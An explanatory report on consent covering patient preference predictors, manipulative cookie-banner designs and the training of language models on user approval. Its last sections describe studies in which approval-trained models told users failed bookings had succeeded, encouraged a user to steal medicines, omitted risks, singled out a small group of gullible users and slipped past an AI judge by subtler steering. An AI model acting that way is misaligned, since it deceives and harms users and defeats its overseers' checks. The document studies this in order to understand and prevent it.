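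When asked what a patient would want, surrogates may partly report their own views. In a study covered by Psychiatric News in *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), surrogates' values and assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence their recommendations. Several studies found doctors even less accurate than surrogates at predicting patients' wishes, so doctors aren't an obvious replacement.

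No forecaster could be right every time, because patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Real decisions may also be harder than the hypothetical ones in these studies, since surrogates at the bedside are often frightened or grieving.

### Predicting from similar people or from personal records

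If relatives add so little to the common answer, a simple rule might predict patients' choices as well as they do. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested one in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). Their rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and doesn't want it otherwise. The rule uses no information about the individual patient, yet it matched patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same cases. Both scores are higher than the 68% in the earlier review, probably because the scenarios here were easier.

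The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal for a patient preference predictor in 2014. As Funer and Hempeler (2026) describe in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the predictor would use large surveys that record people's age, religion, education, attitudes and experiences, along with the treatments they would want in various situations. It would then estimate what a similar patient would choose. The 2007 paper imagines a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics in his condition, that would be strong evidence that he would too.

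Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, propose a personalized version called P4. Developers would fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further, on a smaller set of texts by or about the patient. These could include emails, social media posts, health records and her answers to questions about treatment. They could give medical material more weight by training on it more times than on material such as her shopping history. The system would also estimate how certain she was of her preferences and how much she would want her family involved. In S's case, a survey-based predictor might show that most young women would refuse further tube feeding, while P4 might detect signs in her own writing that she would want it.

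### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025), used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information hospitals are likely to have, and a third used more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

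That result supports using predictors alongside relatives, but it covers a single yes-or-no question. As in the stroke study, the accuracy also needs to be compared with that of always predicting the more common answer. If 65% of participants wanted resuscitation, for example, always predicting yes would be right 65% of the time.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, it correctly predicted 70.5% of 20 new ones. After seeing only five, it predicted 53%, barely better than the half or so expected from guessing. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer, and real patients may be less consistent.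 But GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones might do better.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller study, reported a higher figure. It had 15 people train an AI agent to represent them in decisions about future care, and found 86.7% agreement between the participants and the agent. But nine participants revised at least one preference along the way. If the agent's suggestions prompted some of those revisions, the agreement measures both its ability to predict people's preferences and its influence on them.

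Researchers whom Belanger (2025) interviewed for *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* said that no hospital had deployed such a system by October 2025. One of them, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, had a project at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, that was still conceptual. He was aiming for about two-thirds accuracy, and could check a prediction only if the patient survived to give an answer. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reported in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype of a personalised patient preference predictor (P4). A project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, also describes the system as in development.

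Even a completed prototype would be hard to validate. A patient who dies can't confirm the forecast, and one who recovers may have changed because of the illness. Researchers can test predictions on people who can still answer, ideally shortly before they lose capacity, but they then have to assume that the results also hold for incapacitated patients.

### Whether hypothetical consent has any authority

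Even if a predictor were accurate, it would be unclear why a patient's hypothetical answer should matter when she never gave it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this problem in a critique of John Rawls, who defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". A player might have accepted many rules if asked before a game, but the other players can't enforce them on him just because he would have accepted them. They may have good reasons to enforce a rule, and he might have accepted it for the same reasons, but his hypothetical agreement isn't an additional reason.

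Enoch sets out a more precise version of this last point, which he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the unconscious patient who needs blood, it goes as follows:

1. The transfusion is permissible because she would have consented.
2. She would have consented because she wants to live and cares about people and projects she would otherwise lose.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
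4. So the transfusion is permissible because of what she wants and cares about, and her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

One possible weakness is that "because" may not mean the same thing throughout. Enoch points out that a patient's motives can explain what she would choose without being good reasons for it. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness would refuse blood on religious grounds. Her doctor may think the belief is false, and so not a reason against the transfusion, but still accept that her likely refusal is a reason to withhold blood.

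Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can matter when it reflects deep commitments central to who the person is. Following those commitments protects her nonalienation, though not her sovereignty, even if she never wakes up.

A critic could reply that the patient's commitments alone then justify the treatment and her hypothetical consent adds nothing, an objection Enoch also considers. The dispute makes little practical difference, since the doctor has to find out what this particular patient cared about either way. Dworkin still seems right that a forecast isn't permission from her. The doctor's authority to treat comes from the rules about people who can't decide, and the forecast helps the doctor apply them.

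### The objection from group statistics

If treatment should follow the patient's own commitments, it seems wrong to base it on surveys of other people. The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin have argued that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than an accurate prediction from population data. In the strong form of this objection, a surrogate should use only reasons and evidence that the patient herself used or would have used. A woman deciding whether to accept a feeding tube would probably think about her family, her faith or her fear of dependence, not the percentage of women her age who refuse one. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, describes this threat to autonomy as a key limitation of predictors based on demographics.

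One reply is that this confuses the reason for a decision with the evidence for it. The doctor withholds antibiotics because the man with Alzheimer's disease wouldn't want them, and the survey is only her evidence for that. Doctors also use statistics about other patients to estimate whether a treatment will work, and few people find that disrespectful.

But the comparison isn't exact, because the patient has some control over his preferences but not over his odds of survival. Also, among 100 men like him, a predictor that followed the 90% figure would deny antibiotics to all ten who wanted them. A man with unusual views might prefer to rely on his daughter, who could know about them. The stroke study suggests that she often wouldn't, but he could tell her, whereas nothing he said would change a forecast based only on demographics.

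Earp and colleagues offer P4 partly as an answer to this objection, since it would use evidence from the patient's own life. They also deny that a predictor must appreciate her reasons. Hospitals don't ignore a husband who correctly reports what his wife said she wanted but has no idea why she wanted it.

P4 might also cite evidence that relatives can discuss. In an example that Earp and colleagues quote in their 2026 article, the system cites an email in which John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as Jack's father was after a stroke. Relatives could check whether the email exists and whether John later changed his mind, and they would need to, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had no role in its prediction.

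However, using a patient's personal data doesn't guarantee that a prediction will reflect that patient's views. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who both worked on the Swiss study, warn that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Digital twins that stay close to population averages have a similar weakness. P4 could then present a group statistic as the patient's own opinion, which would be worse than using a survey-based predictor that was open about its source. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that better fine-tuning may solve, but nobody has yet tested a completed P4.

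### When the patient could be asked

Now suppose the patient who needs a transfusion is awake, and a predictor that is right 99% of the time forecasts that she will say yes. Her doctor still has to ask, mainly because she can now decide for herself. Acting on the forecast would take the decision away from her even if the forecast is correct. While she was unconscious, she couldn't decide, so using a forecast didn't bypass her power to do so. Asking would also catch the one case in 100 where the forecast is wrong.

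She may also not have a settled answer until someone asks. Some participants in Sim and colleagues' workshops revised their preferences after further thought, but a forecast based on her old emails gives her no chance to do the same.

An awake patient can also refuse for reasons that a predictor would set aside. Earp and colleagues (2026) say that P4 should predict which treatment fits a person's deeper values, not every choice she would make. If a morbid fear of needles once kept her from agreeing to a drip, they would not treat that as a reason to withhold one when she is unconscious. This moves from hypothetical consent towards idealized consent. That may be reasonable when she can't answer, but if she is awake and competent, her refusal is still binding even if it comes from fear.

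Doctors should therefore use a forecast only when the patient can't answer before the decision has to be made. If a sedated patient will wake tomorrow but needs blood within the hour, her doctors have to rely on what she would probably want. If they are considering an operation that could wait a week, they should let her wake up and ask her, even if they can predict her answer about the operation more accurately than her answer about the blood. A hospital also couldn't justify using a forecast by sedating her before it asked. Predicting a software user's answer while she is at the keyboard is much harder to justify than predicting a patient's answer in an emergency, although the user may have agreed to let the software answer for her.

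Patients could give a similar agreement in advance. The 2007 paper suggests that people could choose between a surrogate and a predictor in their directives, and Earp and colleagues would also let them choose which data P4 may use. A patient might let it read her health records but not her social media posts. The authority to use a forecast would then come from her, as with standing delegation to software.

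Relatives may not accept this arrangement. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using predictors, but a major theme in the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Patients may disagree. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

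Some surrogates also worried that predictors might help to deny patients expensive care. A hospital that saves money when a patient refuses treatment has a financial interest in a forecast of refusal. Without falsifying anything, it could, for example, treat a 60% chance of refusal as enough to stop treatment. Someone without a financial stake should set that threshold, or the patient could set it in her directive.

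Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors could help when a patient has left no guidance, but they want more investment in digital tools that help people write directives while they still can. The two approaches can overlap. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that P4 fill in a draft directive for the person to correct and approve. She could then check the predictions while she is still able to answer for herself. This would work only if she read the draft carefully, and testers' approval of dangerous commands in Claude Code suggests that many people wouldn't. A blank form takes more effort, but she can't complete it just by agreeing with a prediction.

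## Cookie banners and the pursuit of consent rates

The worry that a hospital might profit from a patient's predicted refusal is still hypothetical, but websites have profited from their visitors' consent for years. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies do things she has asked for, such as keeping items in a shopping cart. Others let advertising companies follow her from site to site and choose ads based on what she does there. In the EU, a site must get her consent before setting these tracking cookies, and it usually asks with a pop-up called a cookie banner.

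Ads aimed at a particular person usually sell for more, so sites can earn more when visitors accept cookies. Many sites therefore track their consent rate, the share of visitors who accept, and specialised companies supply them with banners. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) notes that Quantcast, one of the largest suppliers, reported in 2018 that over 90% of users consented.

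### The legal standard

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, a yes counts as consent only if it is a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of what the person wants, expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and French and British regulators have applied the same principle to refusing it.

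A visitor must be able to accept one purpose and refuse another, and the site must name the companies that will process her data. This standard is close to informed consent, but a banner records only a click, which shows at most actual consent.

The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this gap in 2019 in a case about Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery. The lottery's entry page had an already ticked box for accepting cookies. The court ruled that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, because a player might not have read the text beside the box, or even noticed the box.

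### Experiments on position, wording and defaults

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. Each visitor saw one version and learned of the study only after answering or after 30 seconds had passed.

A cookie banner shown as a box in the bottom-left corner got a response from 37.1% of visitors, compared with 2.9% for a bar across the top. The box probably got more responses because it covered the text people had come to read. Whether the banner mentioned "cookies" or "your data" made only a small difference, and a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect.

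Defaults had a far larger effect. One banner listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with a box for each. Utz and colleagues compared their results with data from Cookiebot, a banner supplier with about 2,000 sites in the sample:

| Share of people who answered and accepted everything | Boxes empty at first | Boxes already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping site | 0.16% of 1,239 | 83.55% of 1,380 |
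| Cookiebot's customers | 5.59% of 1.1 million | 98.84% of 2.0 million |

Only the first row comes from an experiment, because Cookiebot's customers chose their own defaults. The percentages also exclude everyone who ignored the banner. About 4,000 visitors saw each version on the shopping site. Of those who responded to the version with ticked boxes, 83.55% accepted, but they were only about 29% of everyone who saw it. A company could truthfully report either figure as its consent rate.

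Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted consent banners into the pages they visited during ordinary browsing. Each person answered 32 banners. Removing "reject all" from the banner's first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points, while listing purposes or companies there lowered it by 9 to 20 points. In 93% of interactions, people did not go past the first page.

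Afterwards the researchers showed participants a record of their answers and asked whether it matched their ideal settings. Eleven of the 40 said it didn't, and another 11 agreed only somewhat. The group was small, young and well educated, so the exact figures may not hold for the wider public. Nouwens and colleagues suspect that most people would cope less well with banners than this group did.

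### How a site raises its consent rate

A site can find the banner that gets the most agreement without knowing anything about what its visitors want:

1. It prepares two versions of the banner.
2. Its software shows each visitor one of them at random.
3. It counts the share of visitors who accept each version.
4. It keeps the version with the higher share and tests it against a new one.

Suppose 55% of visitors accept a banner with equal "accept" and "reject" buttons, and 77% accept one that hides "reject" behind a settings link. The 55% is invented, but Nouwens and colleagues measured the 22-point gap. Since the software assigns visitors at random, both groups have much the same views about tracking, so the design must account for the gap. At least 22 of every 77 people who accept the banner that hides "reject", or about 29%, would not have accepted the one with equal buttons.

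In a simple model, a visitor accepts if

v + d > 0,

where v is how willing she is to be tracked and d is how much the design favours accepting. The consent rate is then the share of visitors for whom v is greater than −d. A site can raise it by giving people better reasons to agree, which increases v, or by changing the layout, which increases d. Changing the layout is much cheaper, and the test can't tell the two apart because it records only clicks. This is a clear case of gaming, since the measure improves although nobody's view of tracking has changed.

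A company can end up with a banner that makes refusing hard without anyone intending it. A designer might try ten layouts because she likes how they look, and a test that compares their consent rates would still favor the one that makes refusing hardest. Ana's assistant had to predict her answers, but a website with enough visitors can find that layout without predicting what any one of them will choose. Training a language model on its users' approval can create the same incentive to shape people's answers.

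### Designs that met the law on paper

Each legal condition ruled out some designs, and sites found others that seemed to comply:

| Legal condition | Design that meets it on paper | Why the yes is still doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before tracking | A notice that continuing to use the site means agreeing | The visitor may never have seen it |
| Get a clear affirmative act | A button that says "Accept", and no other button | She has no way to say no |
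| Don't tick boxes in advance | Empty boxes behind a "Settings" link | Few people open the settings |
| Make refusing as easy as accepting | A bright "Accept" button and a faint "Reject" link | Both take one click, but one is much easier to notice |
| Inform her | A description of every company that gets data | Hardly anyone has time to read it |
| Leave her free to refuse | A choice between accepting tracking and paying | Refusing costs money |

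Some of these designs are plainly illegal. Regulators don't accept continued browsing as consent, but Nouwens and colleagues found that 32.5% of 680 British sites relied on this kind of implied consent in 2019. Where sites described the companies that would receive data, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or about 32 minutes of reading.

Other designs are harder to condemn. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) shows a banner whose optional cookies are off by default. To refuse them, a visitor still has to open the settings and click "SAVE & EXIT", a label that doesn't mention refusing. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) rates banners as likely compliant when their only reject button is in an upper corner or outside the banner, because they offer the same options as an ordinary banner. The paper reports no known specific guidance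 on these designs.

Researchers call such designs dark patterns, meaning interfaces that steer people towards a choice by misleading them or getting in their way. *Circumvention by design* (Soe, Nordberg and colleagues, 2020) examined the consent notices of 300 news sites and found at least one dark pattern in 297.

### Compliance and consent since then

Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 sites in 30 countries for *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, the most recent long-term measurement. Among the 2,479 sites where they detected a banner throughout the period, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024. Their method missed nearly half of the banners that a manual check found, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

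A cookie banner with a reject button can still steer users toward accepting. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the 500 most popular German websites, in which 86% of the banners with a reject option used visual cues to encourage acceptance.

It also cites a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users by Bitkom Research, in which 24% said they accept all cookies, 21% said they reject all and 33% said they customise their choices. These figures are far from Quantcast's 90%, but they are self-reported. In the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, people consented to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 1.3% of answers. People may remember the few times they opened the settings better than the many times they clicked whatever closed the banner. Many users of coding agents also click whatever closes a permission prompt.

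### Penalties for manipulative design

In December 2021 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google and Meta for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Google's fine was €150 million. Google then changed its banner across the EU. Dimova and colleagues found a marked rise in reject buttons on French sites over the following months. In September 2025 CNIL fined Google another €325 million, partly because its account sign-up steered people towards cookies for personalised ads.

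Dimova and colleagues found that reject buttons were more common in countries where regulators had published guidance (a correlation of 0.62) and where they had brought more cases (0.42). Countries that care more about privacy may have more of all three. But the rise in France followed a specific penalty, which makes it more likely that enforcement had an effect.

The research on banners also influenced the EU's Digital Services Act, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023). The act restricts dark patterns on online platforms, but its ban excludes practices that the GDPR already covers, so it adds little to the rules on cookie consent.

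The largest recent penalty concerned subscriptions. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case over its Prime membership. The FTC had accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their proper consent and making it hard for them to cancel. According to the complaint, Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War.

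Amazon didn't admit wrongdoing, but it agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. It can no longer label the decline button "No, I don't want Free Shipping". That label worked by describing refusal as a loss, much as the mortality wording did in the lung cancer experiment.

Large penalties make doubtful consent less profitable. But companies still gain from a higher consent rate, so they have reason to look for the most effective design that a regulator will tolerate.

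### Whether these designs only remove friction

The industry usually replies that many of these designs save people needless effort. Visitors want to read the page, 76% of people in the Bitkom survey found banners annoying, and someone who doesn't mind tracking shouldn't have to tick five boxes to accept it.

Some evidence supports this. Almost nobody accepted everything on the German shopping site when the boxes started empty, but when visitors saw equal "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more accepted than declined. The 0.16% figure therefore probably understates how many people would tolerate tracking. Utz and colleagues suggest that people who don't much mind cookies won't bother to enable them. They also found that people who wanted to refuse were often willing to make five or six extra clicks, so manipulative designs may mainly affect people without strong views.

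But this doesn't justify hiding the reject button. Accepting takes one click whether or not "reject" is on the first page, so moving it to a later page saves nobody any effort and makes refusing take more work. Not everyone who accepts is indifferent, either. Of 94 people who told Utz and colleagues what they thought would happen if they clicked "Decline", 28 expected to lose access to the site. Some people probably accept because of that mistaken belief.

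A company that really wanted to reduce friction could measure it. It could choose the banner that people answer fastest, provided that accepting and rejecting take the same effort, or the banner that produces the answers people most often stand by when shown them again. These measures don't favour a yes over a no, so a company using them would have less reason to hide the reject button.

### Storing the answer in the browser

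Letting people answer once would remove far more friction than any banner redesign. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed this in Article 88b of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. As Dachwitz explains in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (2026), a browser or similar program would store a person's preferences for each site and send them automatically. Sites would have to respect them, although news media would be exempt to protect their advertising income.

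On 21 October 2026 the ambassadors of the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that deletes Article 88b from the proposal, as Rijo reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Their version keeps banners but drops the consent requirement for some purposes, such as measuring ads that are based only on the page being viewed. Users could refuse with one click, and a site would then have to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. None of this is law yet, and negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, which is expected in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

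The Commission had wanted a six-month wait, and the difference could matter because a site asks again only if the visitor refuses. For example, if a visitor who would rather refuse had a 20% chance of clicking "accept" each time she saw the banner, a site that asked twice a year would have a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance of getting a yes within the year. With three requests, the chance would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. People who feel strongly would refuse more consistently than this, but those who are tired or in a hurry might not.

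Google had asked for Article 88b to be deleted, calling it "a proven-failed architecture" in a position paper that Heer quotes in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (2026). Browsers tried a similar signal, Do Not Track, more than 15 years ago, but it failed because the advertising industry ignored it. Article 88b would have made ignoring the signal illegal. The privacy group noyb and its allies are campaigning to restore the article. noyb's *Open Letter* points out that California and many other US states already require companies to honour such signals.

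A stored refusal is easier to defend than a stored acceptance. A refusal is binding even if the person hasn't studied the details, so her browser can reasonably repeat it to a site she has never visited. A general acceptance would cover companies and purposes she has never heard of, so it would hardly count as specific or informed consent. The Commission's site-by-site approach partly avoids this problem, but someone still has to ask her about each site.

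The contest over how to word the question could also move to the browser's settings page. Google makes the most popular browser and earns most of its money from advertising, so it would have a strong interest in the wording there. But regulators would have only a few browsers to inspect, instead of millions of banners.

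## Language models trained on users' approval

Training can favour language model behaviour that gets people to agree, much as testing favours cookie banners that do. Developers often refine a model by having it write responses, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from people's judgements. Some companies have also used reactions from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up.

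### A point for every yes

Suppose training gives Ana's assistant 1 point when she agrees to share her health records and 0 when she refuses. Its expected score is 0.35 if it asks with full disclosure, 0.60 if it asks the short neutral question, and 0.90 if it waits until late evening, when she is tired, and stresses the saving. The late-evening question scores highest, but a yes to it is the weakest evidence of what she would say if informed. After a late-evening yes, the chance that she would also have agreed with full disclosure is at most 39% (35/90), compared with 58% after a yes to the short question.

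The assistant doesn't have to work any of this out. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a standard training objective that rewards high-scoring responses but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly training favours reward. If Ana's assistant began by using the three approaches equally often, and the reward were the chance of a yes, training would change its behaviour as follows:

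| Approach | Chance of a yes | Before training | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late evening, stressing the saving | 90% | 33% | 78% | 95% |
| Short neutral question | 60% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| Full disclosure | 35% | 33% | 5% | 0.4% |

More generally, they prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr) across the original model's responses. The original model must therefore show the behaviour at least occasionally. If an assistant never asked late in the evening, this process could not make it start.

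### Requiring disclosure

One fix is to give the assistant the point only if it showed Ana the full disclosure before she agreed, so that asking the short question earns nothing. But the assistant can still choose when to show her the disclosure, which facts to put first and how to describe them. Suppose Ana says yes to the full disclosure 35% of the time in the morning but 55% late at night, when she skims it. The assistant would score more by waiting until night.

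The designers could fix the wording and timing of the request, and add a quiz to check that the user understood it. Training would then favour whatever gets her to pass the quiz and say yes, which might include hinting at the answers. Each rule removes one way of gaming the score, but the assistant is still rewarded when she says yes, so training will favour any way the designers missed.

### Penalising regret

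The designers could instead subtract a penalty, λ, whenever Ana says yes but would have refused after a week's thought. Assume that whenever she would agree after a week, she would also agree to all three approaches. The chance of a yes that she would later take back is then 70% for the late-evening question, 40% for the short one and 15% for full disclosure. The expected scores are:

| Approach | No penalty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
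|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late evening, stressing the saving | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Short neutral question | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Full disclosure | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Not asking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 1 all three approaches score 0.20. Full disclosure does best when λ is between 1 and about 2.3, and above that the assistant does better by never asking. But this assumes that the designers learn about every regret. If they learn about only half, full disclosure does best when λ is between 2 and about 4.7. The assistant may be able to reduce the share they learn about, for example by reassuring Ana during the week or by not mentioning what the insurer has done with her records. If it halved the number of regrets she reported, the late-evening question would replace full disclosure as the highest-scoring approach at a penalty of λ = 1.5.

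A version of this repair has worked in a simpler case. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two shopping chatbots on ratings from simulated customers. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after customers found out whether the product met their needs. Then 200 people shopped with one chatbot or the other. Right after the conversation, they rated the two about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they knew whether their purchase met their requirements, the rating for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the other's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the item, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

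The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so exaggerating doesn't increase its reward. The method resembles Armstrong and colleagues' proposal to tie the reward to an answer the agent can't affect. The simulated outcomes were also quick and clear, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. But the effects of sharing medical records may take years to appear, and Ana may never trace them back to saying yes. Liang and colleagues accept that more complicated situations will need better simulations.

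### Scoring predicted informed consent

A third option is to ignore Ana's answer when scoring. A separate model would estimate the chance that she would agree if she were fully informed, and the designers would use that estimate as the assistant's reward. The assistant would then gain nothing by choosing when to ask her, but it would also gain nothing by getting her actual consent, so the designers would have to require that separately.

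The estimate can also be wrong, and training tends to favor outputs that are scored too high. The scoring model has to read a description of the request, probably one written by the assistant. Suppose the assistant tries 100 descriptions, and an informed Ana would be equally likely to accept the request under any of them. If the scoring errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 0.25 too high on average. If she had a 35% chance of accepting the request, the highest score would then be about 60% on average.

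Nobody seems to have trained an assistant on exactly this score, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested a related one. It came from a model that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The model didn't reliably discourage "disempowering" responses, which risk giving users false beliefs, replacing their value judgements or leading them to act against their own values. It sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher. A score for informed consent could have similar gaps even if its designers meant well.

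### Training on simulated approval

The most detailed experiment on training for users' approval is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already received safety training, and repeated the following cycle:

1. The model talks with users whom another language model simulates.
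2. The simulated users' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, determine a score for each conversation.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down.
4. Training makes the model's responses in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely.

They used four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
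|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants encouragement to do something harmful, such as using drugs or stealing | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

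The original model behaved well except in some cases in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medicines from her pharmacy and selling them to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

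In the booking setting, users couldn't see that the tool had failed, and they tended to give low ratings when the model admitted it. The trained model often told them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather, and sometimes it asked for more details as if it had never tried to book. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a false confirmation does approve, but she doesn't know what she is approving. Talking her out of the trip is harder to detect, because she may come to think that cancelling was her own idea.

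The advice setting is closest to a request for consent. Simulated users asked, for example, whether online bingo was a safe way to relax or whether they should try smoking. When they went ahead, they had a good experience and often gave the rest of the conversation higher ratings. The model learned to omit the risks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. Ana's assistant could likewise raise its score by leaving out what the insurer may do with her records.

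Williams and colleagues call this behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", a term they think better describes deeper and more lasting changes to what users value.

### Finding the 2% who are easy to manipulate

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy setting so that most simulated users gave high ratings only to sound advice, while the rest still rewarded harmful encouragement. The model could see notes about each user, describing those in the first group as independent and those in the second as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

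Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This policy scores highest because it gets good ratings from both groups. The training found a different approach for each kind of user, whereas a website's banner test usually finds the one design that gets the most agreement overall.

The model could learn which users were manipulable without being told who was gullible. In follow-up experiments, where half the users were manipulable, Williams and colleagues removed the notes on users' character and made the manipulable users' favourite colour red and everyone else's blue. The model learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use gullibility. In another experiment, they gave both groups identical opening messages, so that the model could tell them apart only by talking to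 them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with manipulable users and 20% of those with the others.

This makes the problem hard to find by sampling. If a model misbehaves only with 2% of users, a tester who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none with those users. The model that had learned to target 2% of users also scored no worse than the original on standard benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

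### Why safety training and judges didn't solve it

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to each round of training. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. The examples probably didn't resemble the situations in which the model had learned to misbehave. But adding them improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores might have thought the problem was getting better.

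They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it general instructions, a written set of principles and a five-point scale for harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, the judge could stop the model from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the model then learned to steer people away from booking, a subtler tactic that still scored well. Williams and colleagues had told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but this didn't help much. Requiring disclosure from Ana's assistant could likewise lead it to learn a subtler way of getting approval.

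Missed cases are only part of the explanation. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

### From simulated users to real ones

These experiments show that approval training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real people. The simulated booking tool always failed, and bad decisions in the advice setting led to good experiences, which Williams and colleagues accept is unrealistic. The model was small, although they found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers argue that manipulation could still emerge if only some real users behaved like the simulated ones, because a small minority was enough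 in their experiments.

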